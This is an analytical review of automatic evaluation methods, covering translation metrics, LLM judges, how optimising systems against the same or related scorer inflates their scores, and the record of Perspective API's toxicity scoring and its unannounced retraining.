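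The newest large comparison is from WMT's 2026 shared task. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) republished some of its results. The first column of numbers shows how well score differences between individual translations correlate with differences in human ratings. The second shows how closely a scorer's ranking of whole translation systems matches the human ranking. In both, 1 is best.

| Scorer | Type | Individual translations | Systems |
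|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | LLM judge | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | learned metric | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | shared character sequences | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET XXL | learned metric | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | LLM judge | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| BERTScore | token similarity | 0.496 | 0.858 |

Every scorer in the table ranks systems fairly well, including chrF, which only counts shared character sequences. chrF did better than BERTScore in both columns and ranked systems better than COMET-22. Ranking systems well is therefore weak evidence that a score tracks meaning. Better systems tend to write translations that share more words with the reference, and counting those words is often enough to rank them.

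A scorer's ranking can also change a lot from year to year. In 2025, BERTScore, a similar embedding score called YiSi-1, and chrF were the best at grading individual translations, ahead of the LLM judges. Lavie and colleagues called this surprising. In 2026, BERTScore ranked near the bottom. The measure of agreement and the texts had both changed, so it isn't clear why BERTScore fell.

Correlations also depend on how much the translations vary in quality. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compared automatic scores with expert ratings for two texts by the ancient Greek physician Galen. For the text whose translations ranged from excellent to terrible, BERTScore had a correlation of 0.85 with the ratings. For the other text, whose translations were nearly all good, no automatic score correlated significantly with the ratings.

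BERTScore need not have been less accurate on the second text. Suppose a score is true quality plus an independent error, as in the best-of-n example. Its correlation with quality is then

$$r=\frac{\sigma_Q}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}}$$

The expert ratings of the first text had a standard deviation of 26.2, so a correlation of 0.85 implies an error of about 16.2 rating points. The ratings of the second text had a standard deviation of only 4.8, so the same error would give a correlation of about 0.28. Evaluators of current models mostly compare good answers, so the lower correlation is usually more relevant.

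*In the Blind* reports a similar problem with learned metrics. Three of them agreed with people about which of two translations was better only 56% to 58% of the time, where chance is 50%. In a separate test by Tencent's team, ten professional annotators rated translations between English and Chinese. On average, each annotator's preferences matched the group's expert-revised ratings only 54.7% of the time, so some of the low agreement between metrics and people probably comes from the human ratings.

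### Entailment models and LLM judges as replacements

An entailment model reads two texts together and classifies whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. It seems a natural replacement for cosine similarity because its training data include labelled contradictions. In Frias's first set of edited instructions, an entailment model separated faithful rewrites from edits that changed the meaning with an AUROC of 0.831. On a second set, written in a separate session, the AUROC fell to 0.533. The second set has only 30 edits and 10 faithful rewrites, and the confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so the model could be useless or moderately useful.

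Frias also tried to repair the cosine check by adding word overlap as a second input, fitted on the 80 balanced pairs. The repaired check had a balanced accuracy of 0.750 on the first set of edited instructions, which alone would have suggested that the repair worked, but only 0.533 on the second. In the second set, the faithful rewrites shared from 6% to 79% of their words with the originals, so word overlap was no longer a reliable clue.

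The evidence for LLM judges is better, at least in translation. At WMT26, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol clearly outperformed the similarity scores and learned metrics without using a reference translation. But the judge that uses Llama 3.3 70B is behind chrF in both columns of the results that Tencent's team republished, so the team goes too far in writing that all LLM-based evaluators clearly outperform conventional metrics. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) points out that a judge also depends on how well its language model handles the languages involved. Developers may also have tuned their translation systems with the same judges, and WMT's organisers let human ratings replace the automatic ranking.

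Direct comparisons are rarer outside translation. Mukherjee and colleagues' LLM judge agreed with experts on 85% of chatbot answers, but they report no agreement rate for their cosine scores. Frias suggests a judge that reads both texts as a possible replacement but did not test one, so it is still unknown how well LLM judges would notice a change from "must" to "should".

Tencent's team also built a judge, TransRubric, and calls it far more consistent than people. Its scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points over ten runs, against 15.6 points among ten annotators. The comparison is between repeated runs of one scorer and the opinions of ten different people. A judge that made the same mistake every time would have a standard deviation of zero. The accuracy figures are more informative. TransRubric matched the expert-revised ratings 59.9% of the time,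 more often than seven of the ten annotators.

For numbers, a much simpler check may be enough. Amrhein and Sennrich used a text-matching rule to compare the numbers in each source sentence with those in its translation. It raised false alarms for about 3% of numbers, for example when a translation correctly turned "3 pm" into "15:00". The rule would catch a change from 1970 to 1980.

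## Experiments in which the same or a related scorer shapes and grades the outputs

A scorer that overlooks a "not" or reacts to the word "you" will make those mistakes on any text. Developers can make the problem worse by optimising a system for the scorer. They use the scorer to filter training text, reward the model or choose among finished outputs, and then report its scores for the results. Researchers have tested the effect of this in detoxification, web search, translation and chatbot training. Some also had people rate the outputs, which is the only way to tell real improvement from inflated scores.

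### Perspective as reward and as grader

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic text, using Perspective both as the reward and to grade the result. In each round of training, the model writes continuations of prompts, Perspective scores them, and a program sorts all the continuations so far into five equal groups by score. Each group has its own marker, and the model learns to write text like that group's when the marker precedes the prompt. A penalty keeps the model close to the original GPT-2. In later rounds and in the final test, the marker for the least toxic group precedes every prompt, so the model writes the kind of text that Perspective rated least toxic.

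Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, trained their method on human labels instead. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the raters had marked as toxic, and another on about 1.4 million comments that no rater had marked. Every language model gives each possible next token a number, called a logit, before converting the numbers to probabilities. The method adjusts the main model's logit $z$ with those of the non-toxic copy ($z^+$) and the toxic copy ($z^-$):

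$$z+\alpha\,(z^{+}-z^{-})$$

With $\alpha=2$, the value they used, a token with logits of 3.0, 1.0 and 2.5 ends up with a logit of 0. This cuts its odds by a factor of about 20 relative to a token that both copies rate equally.

The comments used to train these copies came from a Jigsaw competition based on Civil Comments, whose raters had followed Perspective's guidelines. DExperts and its grader therefore share a definition of toxicity. This link is weaker than Quark's because DExperts did not use Perspective's scores in training.

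The Quark paper compared both methods on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations per prompt. DAPT, also compared, further trains GPT-2 on the 2% of web documents with the lowest Perspective scores. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Method | Link to Perspective | Expected maximum toxicity | Probability of toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | none | 0.527 | 0.520 |
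| DAPT | chose the training text | 0.428 | 0.360 |
| DExperts | same rating guidelines | 0.314 | 0.128 |
| PPO | reward | 0.218 | 0.044 |
| Quark | reward | 0.196 | 0.035 |

The two methods that used Perspective as the reward have the best scores. Circularity would produce this pattern, but so would better methods. A direct link to the grader doesn't guarantee a good score. DAPT used training text selected by Perspective score and still did worse than DExperts, probably because filtering web documents gives the model no feedback on its own outputs.

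Lu and colleagues also showed people pairs of continuations and asked which was less rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. People chose Quark over GPT-2 in 21% of cases and GPT-2 over Quark in 7%, but Quark tied with both DAPT and PPO, at 12% each way. The paper nevertheless states that people rated Quark's text as less toxic than all the other methods' text. This is true only for a second set of prompts, from creative writing, where Quark beat DAPT by 16% to 10% and PPO by 15% to 8%.

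DAPT's probability of toxicity, measured with Perspective, was ten times Quark's, and the human comparison in which the two tied was too small to confirm or refute that difference. The Perspective metric counts a prompt if any of its 25 continuations crosses the threshold. If continuations are independent, the two scores correspond to 1.8% of single continuations for DAPT and 0.14% for Quark. People saw single continuations, in at most 200 pairs per comparison, so only three or four pairs would have contained a DAPT text above the threshold. People did see a difference in about a quarter of the pairs, presumably because they also noticed milder rudeness, and by that standard DAPT did as well as Quark.

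For DExperts, people compared 960 pairs of outputs. They rated its text less toxic than GPT-2's more often than the reverse, by 10 percentage points, so at least some of its improvement is real.

Some newer studies grade with Detoxify, which is also trained on Jigsaw's comments. It would be a poor independent check on DExperts, since the two may have been trained on the same comments. *UniDetox* (Lu and colleagues, none of whom worked on Quark) reduced the overlap by taking its toxic training text from a separate hate-speech dataset. It also repeated the grading with Perspective in an appendix, but this second check is not fully independent of the first because both classifiers are based on Jigsaw's labelling scheme.

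### When every search engine uses the grader

The clearest measurement of circularity comes from web search. In TREC, a long-running series of evaluations, research teams submit search systems and human assessors judge whether the retrieved passages are relevant. In one of its 2024 tasks, the systems ranked 100 passages for each of 301 queries. UMBRELA, an LLM judge that prompts GPT-4o for a relevance grade, also assessed the results.

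Upadhyay and colleagues found a Kendall's tau of 0.89 between the two rankings of the 75 submissions. They concluded that UMBRELA's judgments "can replace fully manual judgments" for measuring how well systems perform. Clarke and Dietz (2024) dispute this in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They argue that an LLM judge and a re-ranker, which puts a search engine's results in their final order, both predict how relevant a passage is to a query. A team could therefore build the judge into its own system.

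Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if every team did. They re-ordered each system's passages by UMBRELA's grades and then evaluated the new rankings twice, once with the same grades and once with the human ones. These are the values of tau between the human ranking of the systems and UMBRELA's:

| Systems | As submitted | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
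| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

Among the top 60, the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 8% to 18%. The scores also became too high. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on NDCG, a measure that gives more credit for relevant passages near the top and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. With human grades, the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72.

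The procedure almost guarantees scores this close to 1. If a system sorts its passages by UMBRELA's grades, its order is correct by those grades, and it can lose points only for relevant passages it never found. However, some of the gap between the two sets of scores would exist without re-ranking. Before re-ranking, one submission scored 0.81 with UMBRELA's grades and 0.63 with human grades.

The negative tau is the most striking figure but the weakest evidence, because it comes from only five systems. Five systems form ten pairs, and a tau of −0.40 means that seven are in the wrong order. A random ranking would do at least this badly 24% of the time. No figure is given for the top five before re-ranking, and agreement among the top 20 was already poor before re-ranking and fell only slightly after it.

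Circularity may not explain the whole drop from 0.84 to 0.63. Giving all systems the same final stage makes them more alike, so any evaluator will find them harder to rank. People judged only 27 of the queries, so even the human ranking of systems that score between 0.68 and 0.72 is uncertain. Re-ranking with UMBRELA and grading with an unrelated LLM would be a useful control, but Clarke and Dietz did not run one. The small number of queries also weakens the opposing claim by Upadhyay and colleagues, who relied on the same human judgments.

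Re-ranking with UMBRELA consistently improved the results as judged by people, so developers have a good reason to use an LLM judge inside their systems even if they don't want to game the evaluation. Once a system uses a judge this way, that judge's scores no longer show how much the system improved.

Two submissions from a team at Waterloo, Clarke's university, had very different outcomes. The team designed one to exploit automatic grading, pooling the top results of 15 preliminary runs and having GPT-4o grade them and compare the best ones in pairs. This submission ranked 5th under UMBRELA but 28th under human grading. For the other, the team re-ranked the organisers' baseline with an LLM. This moved the baseline from 7th to 3rd under UMBRELA and from 9th to 4th under human grading, so the automatic score reflected a real gain.

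Much of the dispute is about which systems the claim covers. Upadhyay and colleagues showed that UMBRELA ranked the systems of 2024 roughly as people did, but few of those systems contained an LLM judge. Researchers reuse TREC's data for years to test new systems, more of which will contain such judges. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) draws a comparison with BM25, a standard keyword search method. If BM25's top ten passages defined relevance, BM25 would have perfect precision, and no one would accept that as an evaluation. The paper also quotes the researcher Ian Soboroff's warning that an LLM which supplies the correct answers becomes a ceiling on performance. A system that recognises relevance better than the LLM does would lose points wherever they disagree.

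### Re-rankers that grade their relatives

A developer who avoids using the grader itself may still use a related model. Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* with eight re-rankers from the monoT5, RankLLaMA and Rank1 families. Rank1 models write out their reasoning before they decide. Each re-ranker re-ordered the results of BM25, which gave nine systems including BM25 alone. Each re-ranker then judged all nine.

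Some re-rankers are competent judges. On five years of TREC data, the smallest Rank1 model's agreement with human assessors had a kappa of 0.38 to 0.48, compared with 0.42 to 0.50 for UMBRELA. Someone looking for a cheap, validated judge could reasonably choose a re-ranker.

The judges tended to give their own re-ranker the highest score, for the same reason as in the UMBRELA simulation. A re-ranker sorts passages by its score, and a cutoff on that same score decides which passages count as relevant, so by its own labels it never ranks an irrelevant passage above a relevant one.

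The preference for related models is more informative, because the procedure does not guarantee it. The 7-billion-parameter RankLLaMA judge ranked its own system first and the 13-billion-parameter version second, and the larger judge did the reverse. With human labels, the two systems were nearly equal, with mean average precision (which rewards placing relevant passages early) of 0.457 and 0.451 on the 2019 data. A developer who used one RankLLaMA model for ranking and the other for grading would still get a favourable result, even though the models are different.

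The monoT5 and RankLLaMA judges also rated each other's families second best and Rank1 much lower, sometimes close to BM25 alone. Meng and colleagues interpret this as a bias against models that reason. Rank1 also scored lower against human labels, with a mean average precision of 0.402 for the smallest version on the 2019 data, so part of the low rating may be deserved. But 15% of the passages in that version's top ten had no human label, compared with 4% for the smaller RankLLaMA, and the evaluation gives no credit for unlabelled passages. The assessors had mostly labelled passages that older systems found, so human labels can also favour systems that resemble those older ones.

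### Translation metrics that choose the translations

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call the problem metric interference and define it formally. An ordinary evaluation computes an estimate of quality

$$\hat q=\mathcal M(x,\,h(x),\,r)$$

where $x$ is the source text, $h(x)$ the system's translation, $r$ the reference translation and $\mathcal M$ the metric. Interference occurs when a metric has influenced the translation:

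$$\hat q=\mathcal M(x,\,h(x;\mathcal M'),\,r)$$

Here $\mathcal M'$ can be the same metric or a related one that shares its errors. The interference is direct if the metric chooses among finished translations, and indirect if the metric changes the system itself, for example by selecting training data.

They tested the indirect form by training small Gemma models on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. One model got a random sample, and each of the others got the pairs that a particular metric had scored highest. For English to Chinese, filtering improved nearly all the scores, including most of those that only count shared words or characters, so the filters probably did help. But on each metric, the best score went to the model trained on the pairs that metric had selected, which makes it hard to tell which filter was best.

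For the direct form, a stronger translation model, Tower, wrote 20 candidates per sentence. A metric then chose one of them by the method that Amrhein and Sennrich had used to expose wrong numbers. The baseline is greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. These are the English–Chinese results:

| Chosen by | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
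| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 |
| chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 86.76 |

When COMET is used to select the translations, the COMET score rises by 1.16 points and chrF falls by 3.48. According to a published conversion, a COMET gain of more than one point means that people would prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. That conversion is based on systems that didn't use the metric this way, so it is probably too optimistic here. The fall in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse, because a good paraphrase also shares fewer characters with the reference.

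Pombal and colleagues therefore compared this gain, sentence by sentence, with the gain from switching to a Tower model ten times as large, which did not involve COMET. With the larger model, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for over 70% of sentences. When they used COMET to choose the translations, the share fell to about 63%, mostly because there were more sentences where COMET rose and chrF fell. Even where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. They found a similar distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings from a 2024 translation contest.

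### Why a different metric does not solve the problem

The usual advice is to select outputs with one metric and report scores from another, but the reported scores will still be partly inflated if the two metrics share errors. Most learned metrics have similar architectures and training data, and COMET and BLEURT scores for single translations had a correlation of 0.75. That correlation alone doesn't prove shared errors, since two perfect metrics would also agree completely.

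BLEURT seems to be a weaker check on COMET than the English–Chinese table suggests. In that table, each metric's score falls slightly when the other is used to choose the translations, but the two metrics agreed in the other three translation directions that Pombal and colleagues tested. Even for English to Chinese, the translations chosen with BLEURT had higher COMET scores than their chrF scores would predict, so a metric can still overrate translations when its average score falls.

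LLM judges had the same problem. In Chinese–English translation, using the judge Prometheus 2 to choose outputs raised its own rating from 3.54 to 4.06 and slightly improved the score from another judge, InstructScore. But COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. A developer who checked the results only with InstructScore would have seen a small improvement and missed these declines.

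Human ratings provide the strongest evidence that related metrics can be wrong together. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) generated 128 candidate translations per sentence with Gemini 1.0 Pro and used various metrics to select among them. People then marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. They rated the translations selected with MetricX-QE as worse than those from greedy decoding, but six other learned metrics scored them as better.

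Choosing translations with a single learned metric did not improve their quality as judged by people, and in several cases made it significantly worse. In Chinese–English product manuals, the average error score rose from 1.70 with greedy decoding to 2.60 with MetricX, on a scale from 0 to 25 where lower is better. In English–German speech transcripts, however, the score fell slightly, from 3.59 to 3.37.

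In one Chinese example, an online seller says that an order has not been shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. The greedy translation is clumsy but correct. Selecting with MetricX or xCOMET instead gave a translation that wrongly says the seller does not have the item in stock. Both metrics score a candidate by comparing it with the other candidates, and the form of MetricX used here does not take the Chinese source as input. A fluent mistake that appears in many candidates can therefore get the highest score.

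Earlier studies had found that people prefer translations chosen by a metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mainly from fluency, which modern language models already have. Their human evaluations fit this explanation. Choosing translations with a metric generally made them more fluent for well-resourced languages, but less accurate for most language pairs.

Combining metrics worked better. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the candidates separately by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. The most successful combination included both learned metrics and metrics that count shared words and characters. People rated its translations significantly better than greedy ones overall, and it came first in five of the six language pairs. A flawed translation that ranks high on one metric may rank low on another, as happened with the seller's sentence. The combined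 ranks are still not a fair grade for the translations they were used to select, because combining metrics doesn't remove the errors they share. Only one person rated each translation, although the same person rated all versions of a passage.

### Correcting the inflated metric

Pombal and colleagues propose MintAdjust, a method for correcting the grade. It learns to predict a translation's COMET score from its chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX scores, using translations that COMET didn't influence. When COMET was used to choose a translation, the prediction replaces its real COMET score. If a translation has a COMET score of 90 but its other scores usually go with a COMET score of 86, the corrected score is 86. Training requires no human ratings.

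The test used a Tower system that chose its translations using COMET scores. In the 2024 contest, automatic metrics ranked this system first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not. The table shows soft pairwise accuracy, which measures how closely a metric's confidence that one system beats another matches the confidence from human ratings, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Metric | All comparisons with Tower | Strong competitors only |
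|---|---|---|
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |

MintAdjust's advantage over the uncorrected COMET is negligible across all comparisons and small among strong systems. MintAdjust can remove only part of the distortion because its inputs include related metrics that share some of it. A version limited to metrics that use a reference translation reached 0.8656, but it was the best of 18 variants scored against the same human ratings, so selecting it probably inflated the result a little.

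Although Tower's translations were chosen using COMET, COMET still agreed with human judgments slightly better than MetricX and xCOMET did, so switching to either would not have helped. An independent metric is useful only if it is also accurate, and chrF, which is much less closely related to COMET, agreed with human judgments least.

### Judges and the models trained on their text

LLM judges tend to give higher ratings to text from their own model or model family, a bias known as self-preference. Dietz and colleagues attribute it to how language models work, with a judge rating text more highly if it is close to what the judge would have generated. Self-preference is hard to measure without human labels because a model that writes better answers should win more often with any judge.

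*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that the bias can extend to other models trained on the judge's text. Developers often train a small "student" model on a large model's answers, then use the same large model to grade the student. In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The large models then judged the students in pairs on two standard sets of questions.

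Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$, and let $A_i$ be the average of the win rates that the two judges give to that student. The preference leakage score is

$$\frac12\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

Suppose each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%. Both averages are 50%, so the score is 20%. If the judges agree about the students, the score is zero.

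| Judges and teachers | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The first two rows show large differences between the judges. For evenly matched students, 23.6% would mean that each judge gives its own student 62% of the wins and the other student 38%. GPT-4o and Llama could still be biased despite the near-zero scores in the last row. If both favor the same style, they could overrate both students by the same amount, and the score would not detect it. The main experiment also has no human labels, so it cannot show which of two disagreeing judges is closer to human opinion.

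The score depended on how closely the judge was related to the teacher. Here are the results for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini under different conditions:

| Relation between teacher and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different model, same series | 8.9% |
| Different series, same company | 2.8% |

In the second row, the bias survived almost intact when an intermediate model learned from the judge and then taught the student, so it could also persist through long chains of synthetic data. The last row offers limited reassurance because its judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were older and weaker. If their verdicts were noisier, they would show less preference for any kind of answer.

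The students seem to have inherited their teachers' style. A small classifier trained to identify which student wrote an answer was right 82.4% of the time. The judges did little better than guessing when asked to recognise their own students' answers, yet they still favoured them. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The researchers used a newer Gemini judge for this test, so the starting value differs.

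In a smaller test with human labels, GPT-4 compared answers from its students, such as the early chatbots Vicuna and Alpaca, with answers from other models. Its errors in favour of the students were 17.8 percentage points more common than its errors against them. Paraphrasing the answers left the gap at 18.7 points, although removing style had halved the leakage score in the other test. A correction based on a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

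There is much less evidence from public leaderboards. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on a leaderboard judged by GPT-4 than on one based on human votes. Three models are too few to show that leakage caused such a small difference.

### Which kinds of feedback distort most

The experiments measure distortion in NDCG, COMET points and win rates, which have no common scale, so they do not support a single ranking of methods. Comparisons within a study are safer. Pombal and colleagues found stronger distortion from using a metric to choose finished translations than from using it to filter training data, although the two tests used different translation models. This makes sense because a filter affects the outputs only through what the model learns.

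Li and colleagues found more leakage from imitation than from selection. Fine-tuning the student on the judge's answers gave a leakage score of 23.6%, while training it on the judge's choices between pairs of its own answers gave 5.2%. Choosing between two answers is weak selection, whereas copying 30,000 answers passes on the judge's style directly. Putting a few of the judge's answers in the prompt as examples, with no training, gave −2.7%. The amount of distortion seems to depend on how strongly the scorer's particular preferences affect the outputs, whether through selection or imitation. Sorting by the grader's exact labels is the extreme case, and it produced the nearly perfect search scores.

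The human evidence is best in translation, where people rated thousands of outputs selected using various metrics. In search, it covers 27 queries for the UMBRELA simulation. The main preference-leakage results and the English–Chinese decoding table come only from automatic scorers, so they show that scorers disagree after optimisation but not how much real quality changed.

Neither Quark nor DExperts measured how much Perspective's error in scoring toxicity grew during optimisation. That would require absolute human ratings of random outputs before and after training, plus scores from a classifier unconnected to Jigsaw. The closest result comes from Welbl and colleagues, who found that Perspective's agreement with human raters dropped, though inconsistently, after it was used to filter training data. This result cannot show what happens when Perspective is the reward.

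The missing human evaluation would be affordable. If Perspective's figures are accurate, 0.14% of Quark's continuations and 1.8% of DAPT's are toxic, and human ratings of about 600 random continuations from each model would usually be enough to detect the difference. The same ratings could show whether Quark had learned to write polite hostility that Perspective scores as harmless. Perspective's overall toxicity score could not show this, because such text would be counted as non-toxic.

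## The record of Perspective API, 2017 to 2026

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 to help websites moderate their comment sections. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting with women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The New York Times gave Jigsaw 16 million moderated comments and helped it build a tool that sorts incoming comments for human moderators. Jigsaw advised against fully automatic moderation, because the models would always make some mistakes.

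AI developers then found other uses for Perspective. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, told Tech Brew (2023) that companies like Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to evaluate their models' outputs and to reduce harmful training data. Welbl and colleagues, who used it for both, warned that this was outside its intended use, since it was trained on comments people had posted in discussions.

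### Why researchers chose it

Perspective was free, and researchers could send it a short text without preparation and get back a single number within about a tenth of a second. Jigsaw raised the usage limit on request. The tool eventually covered 18 languages, and by February 2021 it was processing 500 million requests a day (Jigsaw, 2021).

Perspective also compared well with the alternatives. *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020) tested it on tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 British election. Perspective had an AUROC of 0.899 for toxicity, while a well-known academic classifier had 0.745 for hate speech. The two tasks differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But Hartmann and colleagues cite a later study by Tonneau and colleagues, in which Perspective detected hate speech in real-world posts better than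 academic models did, though it still performed poorly in absolute terms.

Jigsaw was also unusually open for a company. It published datasets, model documentation, advice on thresholds, and tests of Perspective's biases. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this openness made Perspective's failures easier to find, and that closed competitors may be no better.

After RealToxicityPrompts and HELM adopted Perspective, researchers had another reason to use it, because comparing a new method with published results required scores from the same tool. Each new paper that used Perspective added to those results.

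### What 241 papers used it for

Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases for research that used or studied Perspective. They found 241 papers and gave each a single category.

| Main use | Papers |
|---|---|
| Testing Perspective as a classifier | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Criticising Perspective | 18 |

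Of these papers, 140 used Perspective as a measuring instrument, so its errors passed into their findings. Hartmann and colleagues describe some that used the toxicity score to measure hate speech or political incivility, which are different from toxicity. Other researchers compared Perspective with human labels for incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress and found an F1 of at most 0.33, even at the best threshold.

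The total is more reliable than the split between categories. The first author assigned the categories by hand, mostly from the passages that mention Perspective. The output of a language model used as a check matched 97% of the decisions about whether to include a paper, but only 80% of the categories. The first author reviewed the disagreements and changed three labels. The review also missed some papers because the researchers could not obtain the full text of 57 candidates.

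### Labelling, filtering and grading with one tool

Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective's errors went round a loop. They distinguish several uses, which fit together as follows.

1. Researchers use Perspective's scores to label data. For one dataset on the sharing site Hugging Face, the user tomekkorbak scored about 7 million documents from the Pile, a large collection of training text, and kept the 100,000 most toxic and the 100,000 least toxic. RealToxicityPrompts also got its labels this way.
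2. Developers score the text they plan to train a language model on, and delete whatever Perspective rates as too toxic.
3. Evaluators give the finished model prompts that Perspective has labelled, and Perspective grades the answers.

Perspective might score a polite insult at 0.1. The first step then labels it "non-toxic", so a classifier trained on the labels learns to accept it. The insult also passes the filter, and the language model can learn to write similar ones. The evaluation then counts these as harmless, and no step requires a person to read the original insult.

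Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, according to a 2023 study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, and the published documentation didn't mention this limit. A developer who used it to filter whole web pages would have kept or deleted each page based on its opening lines.

There is good evidence that each step happened, but much less on how often one model went through all of them or how much the scores changed as a result. Hartmann and colleagues call their evidence for the loop "qualitative". Their counts can't show how often one model went through every step, because a paper that both filtered and graded with Perspective appears in only one category. They also seem to be wrong to list DExperts among the methods trained on labels from Perspective, since its training labels came from human raters.

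Welbl and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on filtering. After they filtered training data with Perspective, their models became worse at predicting text in general, and especially text about and by marginalised groups. The toxicity metrics could not show this decline, because being bad at African-American English doesn't worsen a model's toxicity score. Human ratings of the models also improved, however, so using the same tool to filter and grade doesn't rule out real progress.

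### Silent retraining

Jigsaw retrained Perspective regularly, and researchers could not keep using an older version. Jigsaw announced some changes in an online group but said it could not notify users of every update. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect of these changes by rescoring old texts with the tool.

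They began with RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues had scored before September 2020. When the prompts were rescored in February 2023, the number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% drop, but these counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way. The full sentences shifted even more, with the number in the top quarter of the scale falling from 25,000 to 5,228.

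Many of the largest changes look like corrections. Scores fell from 0.87 to 0.01 for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, and from 0.84 to 0.11 for one beginning "Arthropods are invertebrate animals". The score for a prompt containing "bullshitters" rose from 0.10 to 0.78. The new model that Lees and colleagues describe works without a fixed vocabulary, which may have helped with unusual words, though Jigsaw's silence about updates makes this hard to confirm. Pozzobon and colleagues chose the most extreme cases and did not have anyone rate the other prompts, so it is unclear how much more accurate the newer version was overall.

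Even an improvement to Perspective API makes old and new scores incomparable. A laboratory that scored one model in 2020 and its successor in 2023 could have measured a fall in toxicity even if both models had written exactly the same text. The expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a detoxification method from late 2022, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs a few months later. The UDDIA paper had also copied the scores of competing methods from an earlier paper. When all the outputs were scored at the same time, UDDIA looked worse relative to those methods than it had in the original comparison.

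Researchers often score new outputs but keep the published labels for the prompts, so a single result mixes scores from two versions of Perspective API. This affects the expected maximum toxicity of OpenAI's davinci model in HELM.

| What was rescored | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.382 | 0.244 |
| Outputs | 0.357 | 0.219 |
| Outputs and prompts | 0.403 | 0.230 |

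The second and third rows use the same outputs with the same scores, but both averages are higher in the third. This can happen because rescoring moves prompts from the toxic group to the non-toxic one. Suppose two toxic prompts lead to outputs that score 0.5 and 0.3, and two non-toxic prompts lead to outputs that score 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are 0.4 and 0.15. If the prompt with the 0.3 output moves to the non-toxic group, the averages rise to 0.5 and 0.2. The second row follows the common practice, which makes models look less toxic than a consistent measurement would.

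### The changed ranking in HELM

HELM's toxicity scores were also out of date within months of the benchmark's start in November 2022, because it added new models without rescoring the earlier ones. In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models. HELM's main toxicity metric, the share of outputs that count as toxic, changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th least toxic to 23rd, as its share of toxic outputs on toxic prompts fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

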